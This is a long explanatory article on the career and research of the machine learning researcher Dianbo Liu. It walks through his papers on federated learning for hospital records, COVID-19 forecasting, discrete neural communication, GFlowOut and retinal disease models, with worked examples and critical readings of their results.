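# Dianbo Liu: career and research, from medical machine learning in Boston to Mila and the National University of Singapore

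## Training in Dundee and Boston, and machine learning on hospital data

Dianbo Liu is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he leads the Artificial Scientific Intelligence (ASI) Team, which builds AI to carry out research on its own. He earned his doctorate at the University of Dundee in Scotland and trained in medical informatics in Boston. He then did postdoctoral research with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at the Mila institute in Montreal, and led a group at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard before moving to Singapore.

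A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as the list of drugs a patient has received, and returns an output, such as an estimated probability of death. To train it, a program runs the function on examples with known outcomes, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, researchers test the model on examples they kept out of training.

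A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The outputs of each layer form a vector, a list of numbers that becomes the input to the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate vectors representations, because they describe the original input in a new form that makes the prediction easier. The last unit often converts its sum to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. Without the layers before it, that last unit is logistic regression, a much older statistical method and a useful baseline for more complex models.

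### From gene networks to medical informatics

Liu earned his PhD at Dundee under Timothea Newman, according to the National University of Singapore's *Assistant Professor Dianbo Liu*. During the doctorate he received MIT's Vest Scholarship and spent time as a special graduate student at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. CogAI4Sci, the website of his NUS team under its original name, Cognitive AI for Science, gives the same account. Neither page gives the thesis title or the years of the degree, so the best guide to the dates is the addresses on his papers. *Universal attenuators and their interactions with feedback loops in gene regulatory networks* (Liu, Albergante and Newman, 2016), a preprint posted in September 2016, already lists Liu at Dundee, the Broad Institute and the MIT laboratory.

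The subject of that paper is chains of genes in which each gene turns the next one up or down. In the journal version, Liu, Albergante and Newman (2017) describe each link with the formula

y = (α + β·s·xʰ) / (1 + s·xʰ)

Here x is the concentration of the upstream regulator and y that of its target. The parameter α is the level of y when x is absent, β is its level when x is very abundant, and s and h set the position and steepness of the switch. Because y always stays between α and β, the next gene receives a narrower range of input. If α = 10, β = 2, and s and h both equal 1, raising the level of the first gene from zero to infinity moves the second between 10 and 2, the third between about 2.7 and 4.7, and the fourth between about 3.4 and 4.1. Liu and his co-authors simulated 10,000 chains with random parameters and found that the first gene's effect shrinks exponentially with the length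 of the chain. They found almost no very long chains in the gene networks of *E. coli* and several other organisms, which fits the idea that such chains transmit too little to be useful as switches.

This work is mathematical biology, and Liu's machine learning begins with the Boston papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2017 workshop paper on DeepFaceLIFT, a method for estimating a person's self-reported pain from the face. Liu wrote it with Rosalind Picard, the MIT professor who founded the computer-based study of emotion. He also wrote a 2018 preprint on Genie, a platform for sharing genetic and health data securely, with a group that included the MIT computational biologist Manolis Kellis. Liu then went to Harvard Medical School for a fellowship and studies in medical informatics. During his training he co-founded two start-ups, GeneTank and SecureAILabs, both meant to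 bring AI into the biomedical sciences.

### Federated learning

An electronic health record is a hospital's stored data on a patient, such as diagnoses, drugs, measurements and visits. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care needs many such records, and no single hospital has enough of every kind of patient. Privacy, security and cost make it hard to copy the records of many hospitals into one database. With federated learning, hospitals can instead train one model together by exchanging its parameters, without sharing the records themselves.

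Suppose that the model has a single parameter, w, and that Hospital A has 300 patients and Hospital B has 100. A central server sends both hospitals the starting value w = 0.40. Hospital A trains on its own records and ends at 0.60, and Hospital B ends at 0.20. Each returns its value, and the server takes the average weighted by the number of patients:

(300 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.20) / 400 = 0.50

The server sends 0.50 to both hospitals and the next round begins. The rounds continue until the parameter stops improving. A real network has at least thousands of parameters, and the server averages each one this way.

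Problems arise when the hospitals treat different kinds of patients. Let w be the weight the model gives a certain drug. Doctors at Hospital A reserve the drug for the sickest patients, and training there gives w = 0.80. Doctors at Hospital B use it routinely, and training there gives w = 0. The weighted average is 0.60, which is wrong for both hospitals. In each round, local training moves the two copies apart and the server resets them to the same poor compromise, so the shared model takes longer to settle and then makes worse predictions.

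### Grouping patients without pooling their records

Huang and Liu (2019), in *Patient Clustering Improves Efficiency of Federated Machine Learning to predict mortality*, proposed training several shared models, one for each community of similar patients. Finding similar patients would normally require looking at all the records together, but their three-stage method avoids this.

In the first, each hospital trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short vector and rebuild the input from it. The compressing half, called the encoder, reduces 1,399 yes-or-no entries to 50 numbers. Each entry records whether a patient received a particular drug in the first 48 hours of intensive care. The hospitals send only their encoders' weights to the server, which averages them into one common encoder.

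In the second stage, each hospital runs this encoder on its patients and sends the server a single vector, the average over all of them. The server groups these averages with k-means clustering, which places K centre points so that every average lies close to one of them. The hospitals can then assign each patient to the nearest centre.

In the third stage the server sends out K copies of a prediction network. Every hospital trains all K copies on all of its patients and reports how many of its patients belong to each community. For community k the server computes

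wₖ = Σ mₖᶜ wₖᶜ / Σ mₖᶜ

where wₖᶜ is the parameter that hospital c returned for model k, mₖᶜ is the number of its patients in community k, and the sums run over the hospitals. So the specialisation comes entirely from the averaging. Go back to the two hospitals and say that 270 of A's patients and 10 of B's fall into the first community, and 30 of A's and 90 of B's into the second. The first model gets w = (270 × 0.80 + 10 × 0) / 280 ≈ 0.77, close to what suits Hospital A. The second gets (30 × 0.80 + 90 × 0) / 120 = 0.20, much closer to Hospital B.

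The data came from eICU, a public database of 200,859 intensive care patients at 208 American hospitals. Huang and Liu randomly selected 560 patients from each of 50 hospitals, for a total of 28,000. (Their paper once gives the total as 280,000, an error that VentureBeat repeated.) They used the drug entries to predict death in the unit (4.98% of patients) and stays of eight days or more (6.12%). When they divided the patients into five communities, the groups made some clinical sense. One had an excess of neurological and endocrine diagnoses, and another had an excess of lung, heart and digestive disease. When they clustered whole hospitals instead, one group consisted of seven hospitals, all in the South.

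They compared the method with ordinary federated learning, which trains one model for everybody, and with a model trained on pooled records. Their main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They tested on held-out patients from the same 50 hospitals, and also trained on 35 hospitals and tested on the other 15.

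| Outcome | Tested on | Pooled records | One federated model | Five community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Same hospitals | 0.737 | 0.690 (101 rounds) | 0.698 (75 rounds) |
| Death | New hospitals | 0.681 | 0.652 (66 rounds) | 0.658 (37 rounds) |
| Long stay | Same hospitals | 0.708 | 0.636 (123 rounds) | 0.651 (87 rounds) |
| Long stay | New hospitals | 0.619 | 0.621 (75 rounds) | 0.640 (23 rounds) |

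With five communities, clustering beat the single model in every comparison, but by small margins. For patients of the same hospitals, it recovered only about a fifth of the AUC that federated learning had lost relative to pooled records, and Huang and Liu give no confidence intervals. The gain in predicting deaths looks larger when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which better reflects how well a model finds rare cases. That score was 0.143 with five communities, compared with 0.111 for the single model and 0.145 for pooled records. With ten communities, it fell to 0.107, below the single model.

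The method needed fewer rounds than ordinary federated learning but more model transfers, because every hospital receives and returns five models in each round. Seventy-five rounds therefore required 375 transfers each way, compared with 101 for ordinary federated learning, and the other rows of the table show the same pattern. Huang and Liu acknowledge the extra load per round as a limitation. The method does save waiting time if the rounds themselves are the slow part.

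The five models also performed unevenly, with AUCs for deaths ranging from 0.756 in the best community to 0.618 in the worst. The worst community held 6,726 patients, with an excess of heart disease, transplants and cancer, and Huang and Liu point out that it lay farthest from the others. However, they compared its score with the single model's score on all patients, so it is unclear whether predictions for these patients would have been better without clustering. They also argue that nobody could easily reconstruct drug lists from the encoded averages, because the autoencoder's decoder is discarded. That is plausible for an average over 560 people, but they did not test it by attempting an attack.

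In these years Liu worked on other variants of federated learning for medical records, including LoAdaBoost (2018) and FeARH (2021). He returned to the subject in Singapore.

### Forecasting COVID-19 in Chinese provinces

By April 2020 Liu was affiliated with Boston Children's Hospital and the Department of Pediatrics at Harvard Medical School. Both affiliations are listed on *A machine learning methodology for real-time forecasting of the 2019-2020 COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), a preprint he wrote with Leonardo Clemente, Canelle Poirier and others. Mauricio Santillana led the work at the hospital's health informatics program. The journal version, *Real-Time Forecasting of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Chinese Provinces* (Liu, Clemente and colleagues, 2020), followed in August.

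The aim was to predict the number of newly confirmed cases in each province two days ahead. The team drew on four sources:

- daily reports from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, as first published and without later corrections
- the frequency of three fever and COVID-19 searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine
- the number of related articles on 311 Chinese media sites
- forecasts from GLEAM, a simulation of how infected people travel and pass on the disease

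GLEAM is a mechanistic model: its equations describe transmission itself, whereas the other inputs are only signals that may move with the case numbers.

The case reports began on January 10, and the team added them up over two-day windows to smooth out noise, so each province had only about a dozen data points at the first forecast on February 3. To compensate, the team grouped provinces whose case curves rose and fell together and trained one model per group, redoing the grouping on every forecast date. They also resampled each data point 100 times and added a little random noise to the copies, a technique called data augmentation. This makes the fitted model less sensitive to random variation in a few data points, though it adds no new information about the epidemic.

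The model is a linear regression with a restriction known as LASSO. An ordinary regression predicts cases as a weighted sum of the inputs, using the weights that minimise the squared error. LASSO also sets a fixed limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This makes many weights exactly zero, which guards against fitting noise when there are many inputs and few examples. The team ran the whole procedure 20 times for each date and averaged the forecasts.

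For comparison they used the persistence rule, which repeats the latest two-day count as the forecast. A regression on the province's own last three counts had a smaller error than the persistence rule in only five of the 32 provinces. Adding searches and news raised this to seven, grouping the provinces raised it to 17, and data augmentation raised it to 25. With GLEAM as a further input, the full method had a smaller error in 27 provinces, all except Shanxi, Liaoning, Guangxi, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The grouping and the augmentation therefore account for most of the improvement in error. GLEAM contributed more to the shape of the forecasts. On correlation with the true curve, the method beat the persistence rule in 18 provinces without GLEAM and in 26 with it.

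The test ran from February 3 to February 21, 2020, enough for roughly ten forecasts per province. Cases were falling throughout under strict public health measures. When cases fall steadily, the persistence rule always forecasts too high, so a method that picks up the downward trend has an advantage. The results show that a model can pick up that trend from very little data, which the simpler regressions mostly failed to do. They provide no evidence that the method could have warned of a rise or found a peak. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they had used the growth phase for training and had none of it left for testing.

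### Predicting missed appointments

Santillana was also the senior author of Liu, Shin and colleagues (2022), *Machine learning approaches to predicting no-shows in pediatric medical appointment*, which came out after Liu had begun to publish with Bengio at Mila. It covers 161,822 appointments for 19,450 patients at one primary care clinic of Boston Children's Hospital between January 2015 and September 2016. Families missed 20.3% of these appointments without cancelling. The task was to predict, when an appointment was booked, whether the family would miss it this way.

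About 77% of the records lacked at least one item, such as the type of insurance or the mother's level of education. Deleting them would have left less than a quarter of the data, and a model trained only on complete records could not handle a new patient with a missing item. The team added yes-or-no entries to mark whether each item was missing and, where the clinic had noted it, why. The mother's education had three such entries: the family declined to answer, the staff were unable to ask, or the information was unavailable for some other reason. The model could then use the gaps themselves as evidence. Adding the incomplete records to the training set raised the AUC on complete records slightly, from 0.970 to 0.973. The team also tried imputation, which fills each gap with a value predicted from the other fields, but found no significant gain over the markers.

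With weather data included, the network reached an AUC of 0.975. It identified 83% of the missed appointments, and about 17% of its alerts were false. The weather data raised the AUC by only about 0.003. They described the day of the appointment, whose weather can be forecast at booking only if the visit is a few days away.

Simpler methods came close to this accuracy. On complete records, the network caught 83.0% of missed appointments, and 80.7% of its alerts were correct. Logistic regression caught 80.2%, with 78.4% of alerts correct. The persistence rule, which assumes that a family will do what it did last time, caught 77.2%, with 78.9% correct. Past no-shows were the strongest predictor in the network as well. The team conceded that the extra computation the network needs may not be justified in practice, and a clinic with a modest budget could reasonably use logistic regression instead.

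All the data came from one clinic, so it is hard to tell how well either would do elsewhere. The methods section also describes a random split of records, and patients had about eight appointments each, so the same child could be in both the training and test data. The reported accuracy is therefore a better guide to families the clinic already knows than to new ones.

The team removed race, ethnicity, language and the need for an interpreter from the inputs. They were concerned that a clinic might double-book the patients predicted most likely to miss appointments, which would give already disadvantaged families worse appointment slots. Accuracy did not fall significantly, and it differed by less than 1% between racial groups. Some related information may have remained in the inputs, because the marker for missing race data was one of the two most important markers for missing items.

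## Postdoctoral research with Yoshua Bengio at Mila

Mila is a machine learning research institute. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on deep neural networks.

Liu was at Mila by April 2021, the date of *hBert + BiasCorp* by Onabola, Ma and colleagues (2021). A paper from October 2022 still lists Mila as his only affiliation, and the June 2023 version of another paper adds the Broad Institute, so he probably spent about two years at Mila. He worked mainly on the design of neural networks in this period, although dblp also lists two papers on federated learning that he and Bengio published in 2022.

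Liu published repeatedly with several co-authors. Alex Lamb of Mila was joint first author of Liu's first large paper there. Anirudh Goyal, also at Mila, and Michael Mozer of Google and the University of Colorado worked with Liu on that paper and later ones. Kenji Kawaguchi, another regular co-author, had moved from Harvard to NUS by February 2022. CogAI4Sci lists ten people as Liu's mentees at Mila, including Bonaventure Dossou.

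### Messages built from a codebook

Many neural networks consist of components that send each other vectors. In a graph neural network, for example, each object in a scene has its own node, and the nodes exchange vectors along edges. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each position in the input gathers information from the others through attention. Attention is a weighted average of vectors, with the largest weights on those that best match a query computed at the receiving position.

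These vectors can take any value, so in a new situation a component may receive messages unlike any in its training. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) restricted the messages to a fixed vocabulary. They compared this to human language, in which two people may picture a cat differently but still understand each other when they use the word "cat".

Their method builds on vector quantization, which replaces a continuous vector with the nearest entry in a finite learned list called a codebook. The method cuts each message into segments and replaces each one separately. Suppose the codebook holds only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a component sends (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The first half is closer to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1), so the receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1). A slightly different message, such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9), arrives as the same vector, so the method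 removes small disturbances.

A codebook with L entries allows Lᴳ possible messages when each message has G segments. Sixteen entries and four segments allow 16⁴ = 65,536 messages. Without segments, the codebook would need an entry for each one. Doubling the number of entries raises the total to about a million, and doubling the number of segments instead raises it to 4.3 billion.

The replacement step makes training harder, because a small change in a segment usually leaves the chosen entry the same and so gives no direction for improvement. Liu and his co-authors used a solution from an earlier model, the VQ-VAE: the program passes the correction back to the sender as if the replacement had not happened. It also adds two terms to the loss for each segment s and its chosen entry e:

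‖sg(s) − e‖² + 0.25 ‖s − sg(e)‖²

The symbol sg means that training treats the quantity inside as a constant. The first term therefore moves the entry towards the segment, and the second keeps the segment close to the entry.

The theoretical argument concerns the gap between a network's average loss on its n training examples and its expected loss on new ones. For the share of the loss that comes from any one possible message, Liu and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ this gap is at most

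α √[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

where α is the largest possible loss. The proof first bounds how far the observed frequency of a message can stray from its true probability. Requiring this bound for all Lᴳ messages at once adds ln(Lᴳ), which equals G ln L. Continuous messages of m numbers have no such finite list, so the proof covers their space with small balls. This replaces G ln L by m ln(4√(nm)) and adds an error term for the variation inside each ball. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and messages of 100 numbers, the limit is about 0.20α for continuous messages, before the extra term, and 0.027α with 16 entries and four segments.

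The guarantee is much weaker for the whole loss, because adding up all messages, as the appendix does, replaces G ln L with 4Lᴳ ln 2. In the example, this raises the term from 11 to about 182,000, which makes the bound useless with 10,000 examples, and the continuous version is even worse. The theorems also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data, but most of the experiments deliberately changed the test conditions.

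One experiment used Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of pictures of coloured shapes with questions about them. A transformer with eight-segment messages answered 88.0% of questions about pairs of objects correctly, compared with 76.0% for the same transformer without a codebook. On questions about three objects, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.7%. Accuracy on questions about a single object, which need little communication, rose only from 97.8% to 98.8%.

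In another, graph neural networks predicted the next state of eight Atari games from different starting points than in training. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how close the prediction was to the true state compared with other candidates. The average score rose in all eight games, including from 0.144 to 0.297 in Pong and from 0.199 to 0.288 in Alien, but only from 0.923 to 0.950 in Boxing. Six of the gains are described in the text as statistically significant, although only five of the p-values in the table are below 0.05.

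The team also tried discretizing other parts of the networks. In a network of recurrent modules that added numbers, this worked better than the original design but much worse than discretizing the messages. In the graph networks, discretizing the edge vectors before they were summed gave worse and less stable results. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from the shared vocabulary, not just from rounding numbers anywhere in the network. Liu kept using codebooks after leaving Mila, including in 2024 papers on federated learning and drug combinations.

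### Letting the coarseness vary

With a fixed codebook, a network has the same number of possible messages for a simple scene as for a complicated one. In *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) gave the network a pool of codebooks with different sizes and numbers of segments. For each message, the network selects a codebook by comparing a query computed from the message with each codebook's learned key. A penalty proportional to G ln L, where G is the number of segments and L is the codebook size, discourages it from always choosing the finest codebook. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023.

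The theory extends the earlier bound to depend on the average of √(G ln L) over the examples, so a few difficult inputs can use fine codebooks without loosening the bound much for the rest. However, each additional codebook loosens the bound through a term that grows with √(N/n) for N codebooks.

On seven Atari games and a grid world of moving shapes, the team reported an improvement over a fixed codebook in seven of the eight tasks. This count uses the better of two adaptive versions for each task; each version alone did better than the fixed codebook in six. The score in Space Invaders rose from 0.199 to 0.258, but in Ms. Pac-Man it fell from 0.135 to below 0.06. Many of the other differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

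The team also tested the method on messages between cooperating agents. In that test, the fixed codebook had 16 entries and one segment, while the adaptive method could use up to 256 entries and four segments. Some of the adaptive method's advantage may therefore come from richer messages. The network also selected coarser codebooks for the games it predicted badly, although hard games might seem to need finer messages. Liu and colleagues suggested that hard tasks may benefit from a stronger restriction, or that training may have failed to find the right level.

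### Cooperating agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action using a policy, a function that gives each possible action a probability. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. Often a second network, the critic, provides this expectation by estimating the reward still to come.

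When several agents train together, each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn. A common remedy is to give the critic every agent's observations during training. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations, so the agents can act separately after training, without the critic.

In *Stateful active facilitator* (2022), Liu, Shah and colleagues built HECOGrid, a set of test environments in which agents search a grid for treasure. Its two main settings are the coordination level, which is the number of agents needed to collect one treasure, and the heterogeneity level, which is the number of zones across which the same action has different effects. For example, a command that turns an agent left in one zone may move it forward in another.

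The facilitator adds a shared memory and a pool of policies to the usual design. The memory has a fixed number of slots. During training, each agent encodes its observation as a message, attention combines the messages into the slots, and each agent retrieves what is relevant to it. Only the critic uses the result, so the agents don't need to communicate after training. At each step, an agent selects one policy from the pool based on what it observes, so different policies can specialise in different zones.

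The team trained agents for 10 million steps and compared the facilitator with two standard methods: MAPPO, which has a central critic, and IPPO, in which every agent learns alone. The facilitator did best at coordination levels 1 and 2 in all three HECOGrid environments, and at most heterogeneity levels. But when a treasure needed two agents instead of one, the performance of all three methods fell by more than half, and when it needed three, none of them learned anything useful.

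The team trained a version without the policy pool to see which part mattered. The shared memory helped throughout, while the pool helped mainly when the zones differed. Agents trained at coordination level 2 and tested at other levels did better than MAPPO agents in one environment and worse in another. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, and no later title in dblp's list, which runs to September 2024, is an obvious sequel.

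In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues tested the idea from neuroscience that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention and can use it to understand the attention of others. In preliminary experiments with several agents, those that used such a model as a recurrent internal control performed best. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) further supported the idea, as agents with an attention model judged the attention of others more accurately and did better at painting a scene together.

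### Dropout with generative flow networks

Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. One way to estimate their uncertainty that takes little computation is to use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. A list of zeros and ones, called the mask, records which units are off and on. If dropout stays on after training and the network processes the same input with many different masks, the disagreement between its predictions gives a measure of uncertainty.

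Ordinary dropout draws each entry of the mask independently, regardless of the input. In *GFlowOut*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted to learn which masks suit which inputs. Many quite different masks may work equally well, and a method that finds only one would understate the uncertainty.

They therefore used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a type of model that Bengio and his colleagues had introduced in 2021. It builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. If three objects have rewards of 4, 4 and 2, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A system that only maximises reward could settle on the first and never produce the equally good second, a problem known as mode collapse.

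The version in GFlowOut trains with the loss

(log [Z · P / R])²

where P is the probability of the steps that built the object, R is its reward and Z is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. In the example Z should be 10. If the network produces the first object with probability 0.4, then 10 × 0.4 / 4 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, and nothing needs to change. If the probability is 0.8, the ratio is 2 and the loss is positive, so training lowers the probability.

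GFlowOut builds the complete mask one layer at a time, taking into account the masks already chosen. The reward is the probability that the masked network gives the correct label, multiplied by the prior probability of the mask. During training, the mask generator receives the correct label along with the input. New cases have no label, so a second generator learns to imitate the first from the input alone. The program then draws 20 masks and averages the predictions.

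The team compared GFlowOut with ordinary dropout and with two earlier methods that learn their dropout rates, concrete dropout and contextual dropout. They trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 picture collections and tested them on rotated pictures. They also used the uncertainty estimates to separate familiar pictures from photographs of house numbers, which were not in the network's training data. This second test also included deep ensembles, a strong but computationally demanding method that trains several networks separately.

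| Method | Accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on rotated CIFAR-100 | AUC for unfamiliar pictures (CIFAR-10) | AUC for unfamiliar pictures (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 27.0% | 15.7% | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Concrete dropout | 30.7% | 16.4% | 0.909 | 0.795 |
| Contextual dropout | 29.1% | 15.9% | 0.915 | 0.812 |
| Deep ensembles | not tested | not tested | 0.935 | 0.842 |
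| GFlowOut | 31.0% | 17.0% | 0.955 | 0.839 |

GFlowOut's clearest gain was in recognising unfamiliar pictures. On rotated pictures, it was less than a percentage point ahead of the next method, and every method got most of them wrong. In a larger test, where a transformer answered questions about images, GFlowOut scored slightly below concrete dropout on clean images (66.1% against 66.9%) and almost the same on noisy ones. Training with GFlowOut took about twice as long as with ordinary dropout.

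Liu also returned to the intensive care records he had used in Boston. The team trained the network on 4,500 patients at one hospital to predict which patients would die, based on the drugs they were given, and tested it on 4,018 patients at another. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for deaths and for survivors and gives both groups equal weight. With GFlowOut, the network scored 0.536, compared with 0.528 for concrete dropout and 0.49 for ordinary dropout. Predicting that every patient survives would also score about 0.49, so even the best result was weak. The appendix describes a different split of the data, with 58 hospitals and more than 120,000 patients for training and validation, so it is unclear which experiment produced these numbers.

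GFlowOut appeared at the ICML conference in 2023. Liu and others later used it to detect eye disease in *Enhance Eye Disease Detection using Learnable Probabilistic Discrete Latents* (2024). He also wrote several other papers on GFlowNets.

Diversity was also the aim of a project on antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that organisms make to defend themselves against microbes. In *Graph-Based Active Machine Learning Method for Diverse and Novel Antimicrobial Peptides Generation* (2022), Dossou, Liu and others used active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that researchers label next. They linked similar candidates in a graph and used the resulting groups to select a varied subset.

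### The Humanitarian AI team

Liu also led Mila's Humanitarian AI team. Two papers from 2021, with Liu and Bengio as the last two authors, apply machine learning to social and environmental problems.

One paper is about racist comments online. Onabola and colleagues collected 139,090 texts, almost all from Fox News and Breitbart News, with about 8,000 from YouTube. They searched for words related to race, kept the comments with the most negative language, and added random comments from the same pages for comparison. Paid workers had labelled the first 45,000 by the time the paper appeared. Three people rated each comment for bias on a scale from 0 to 5 and stated how confident they were.

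The raters often disagreed. A common cut-off for agreement would have removed 90% of the data, so the team instead trained the model to predict the probability of each score, weighted by the raters' confidence. If three raters gave scores of 4, 3 and 2 with confidences of 4, 3 and 5, the model learned to assign those scores probabilities of 33%, 25% and 42%.

The model, hBERT, is a version of the language model BERT in which the team replaced some attention layers with smaller ones. Its top choice was correct for 64.1% of the test comments, compared with 60.2% for the original BERT. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, so the test may have covered as few as 128 comments, and hBERT may have classified only five more of them correctly. Precision was high for a score of 3 but much lower for the other scores. The team announced a browser extension for reporting racist text, which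 the model's accuracy would have limited.

The other paper, *FloW* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), presents a dataset for detecting rubbish in rivers and lakes. Small unmanned boats can collect the rubbish before it reaches the sea, but bottles and cans look tiny from a distance, and reflections on the water hide them. The team described the dataset as the first for this task recorded from such a boat. Orca-Uboat's boat gathered the data over three months. Most of the authors were at Tsinghua University or Orca-Uboat, and five were at Mila.

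The dataset contains 2,000 pictures with 5,271 labelled pieces of waste, more than half of them small, and another 4,000 frames that pair a picture with a radar measurement. Radar works in glare that makes camera images unusable. Standard detection programs had fairly low accuracy on the data. The problem was still open three years later, when Qiao, Yang and Wang (2024) released another dataset for it in *IWHR_AI_Lable_Floater_V1*, citing the same difficulties with light and small objects.

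## The move to Singapore, medical AI and the Safe Generative AI workshop

After Mila, Liu became a group leader at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where he was working by June 2023. *Uncertainty-Based Extensible Codebook for Discrete Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Data Silos* (Zhang, Cao and Liu, 2024), a preprint from February 2024, still lists the Broad Institute as his affiliation, but by April 2024 his team's website listed him at NUS. Affiliations on papers often lag behind a move, so he may have started in Singapore somewhat earlier.

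Four NUS departments list Liu. National University of Singapore's *Assistant Professor Liu Dianbo* (2024), from the Department of Biomedical Informatics, lists him as an assistant professor there and in the Department of Ophthalmology, both part of the Yong Loo Lin School of Medicine. The ophthalmology page gives the same titles. National University of Singapore's *Dr LIU Dianbo* lists him as an assistant professor of biomedical engineering with a joint appointment in ophthalmology. In electrical and computer engineering he is an assistant professor "by courtesy", a title universities usually give to someone whose main post is in another department.

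According to CogAI4Sci, his team at first had two branches, one for AI inspired by cognitive science and one for AI in biomedical research and medical practice. In biomedicine, the team hoped to help double average life expectancy worldwide. In machine intelligence, it wanted to draw on human creativity, memory and attention to build self-conscious systems that can "learn, train, understand and create independent of human intervention". It also committed to "contributing to AI safety issues related to cognitive science inspired machine intelligence", without naming a particular risk or project. By August 2025, the biomedical informatics page described the narrower goals of building representations from discrete parts and predicting the effects of treatments.

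### A model for eye diseases

The post in ophthalmology brought Liu into a large group around Ching-Yu Cheng of NUS and Huazhu Fu of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) presented RetiZero, a model that recognises diseases from photographs of the fundus, the back of the eye, in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy in Rare and Common Fundus Diseases*. Liu is the 26th of 49 authors, and the corresponding authors are Cheng, Fu and Haoyu Chen of the Joint Shantou International Eye Center, so Liu contributed to the project but did not lead it.

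Most earlier models of this kind could recognise only the few diseases in their training labels. The team collected 341,896 images with accompanying text, covering more than 400 diseases. About 303,000 came from public datasets and the rest from medical publications and websites. Twelve ophthalmologists gathered and cleaned the material.

RetiZero combines two kinds of training. In one, the program hides parts of an image and the network learns to fill them in, which teaches it fine detail. In the other, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to produce similar vectors for an image and its description, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs. To diagnose a new image, the program compares the image's vector with the vector for the name of each candidate disease and ranks the names by similarity. The model can therefore include a disease in this ranking without further training on labelled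 examples of it, which is useful for conditions that clinicians rarely see.

The harder of two tests used 7,007 clinical images in 52 categories, many of them rare diseases. RetiZero ranked the right category first for 36.0% of the images and among its first five for 75.6%. An earlier model of the same type, FLAIR, reached 9.2% and 34.0%.

The team then gave 104 of these images, two from each category, to 19 ophthalmologists in Singapore, China and the United States. The doctors' accuracy ranged from 33.7% to 78.8%, with a median of 58.2%. RetiZero's first three suggestions included the right answer for 63.5% of the images. The abstract reports that this was better than the average doctor, but it gives the model three attempts and the doctor one. RetiZero's first suggestion was right for only 30.8% of the images, a lower score than the least accurate doctor's.

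The model did much better when it searched for similar images instead of comparing disease names. Its closest match had the right diagnosis 68.4% of the time, more than most of the doctors achieved. However, this method needs labelled images to search, and in the main retrieval test these came from the rest of the same dataset, which may have included other pictures of the same patients.

A week later the doctors read the 104 images again, this time with RetiZero's suggestions, and 18 of the 19 improved. Average accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.4% among doctors with up to five years of experience, and from 62.3% to 69.0% among those with more than ten. The doctors changed 407 of their 1,976 answers, and 279 of the changes corrected a mistake. The group averages imply a net gain of about 151 correct answers, so nearly all of the other 128 changes must have replaced a correct diagnosis with a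 wrong one. Because every doctor had help only in the second round, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

Liu had a more prominent part in *Re-timing Mortality Risk through Individualized Modeling of Lifespan Trajectories*, which the National University of Singapore lists as a 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. He and Cheng are joint last authors, a position that in medicine usually goes to the senior researchers, and both are corresponding authors. Fu and Meng Wang, joint first author of the RetiZero paper, also took part. The paper estimates a person's risk of death by modelling the course of their life, a subject close to the team's early interest in life expectancy.

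### Giving more weight to similar patients

Liu also returned to federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together without sharing their records. In Boston, he and Li Huang had dealt with differences between hospitals by training a separate model for each community of similar patients. In *FedWeight*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead studied how other hospitals could train a model that suits the patients of one target hospital. The paper, a collaboration with McGill University and Mila, came out in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2025, with Liu as one of three corresponding authors.

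The method corrects for covariate shift, a difference between two sites in how common various kinds of patient are. First, each hospital trains a density estimator, a model that estimates how likely a given patient record is at that hospital. The target hospital sends its estimator to the others, called source hospitals. Each of these then calculates a weight for every one of its own patients:

weight = probability of the record at the target hospital / probability of the record at the source hospital

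Suppose 6% of patients at the target hospital have a certain combination of drugs and test results, compared with only 2% at a source hospital. Each source patient with that combination gets a weight of 3, so a prediction error on that patient counts three times as much in training. A combination found in 5% of patients at the target hospital and 10% at the source gets a weight of 0.5. The source hospitals train on the weighted data, and the target hospital combines their parameters.

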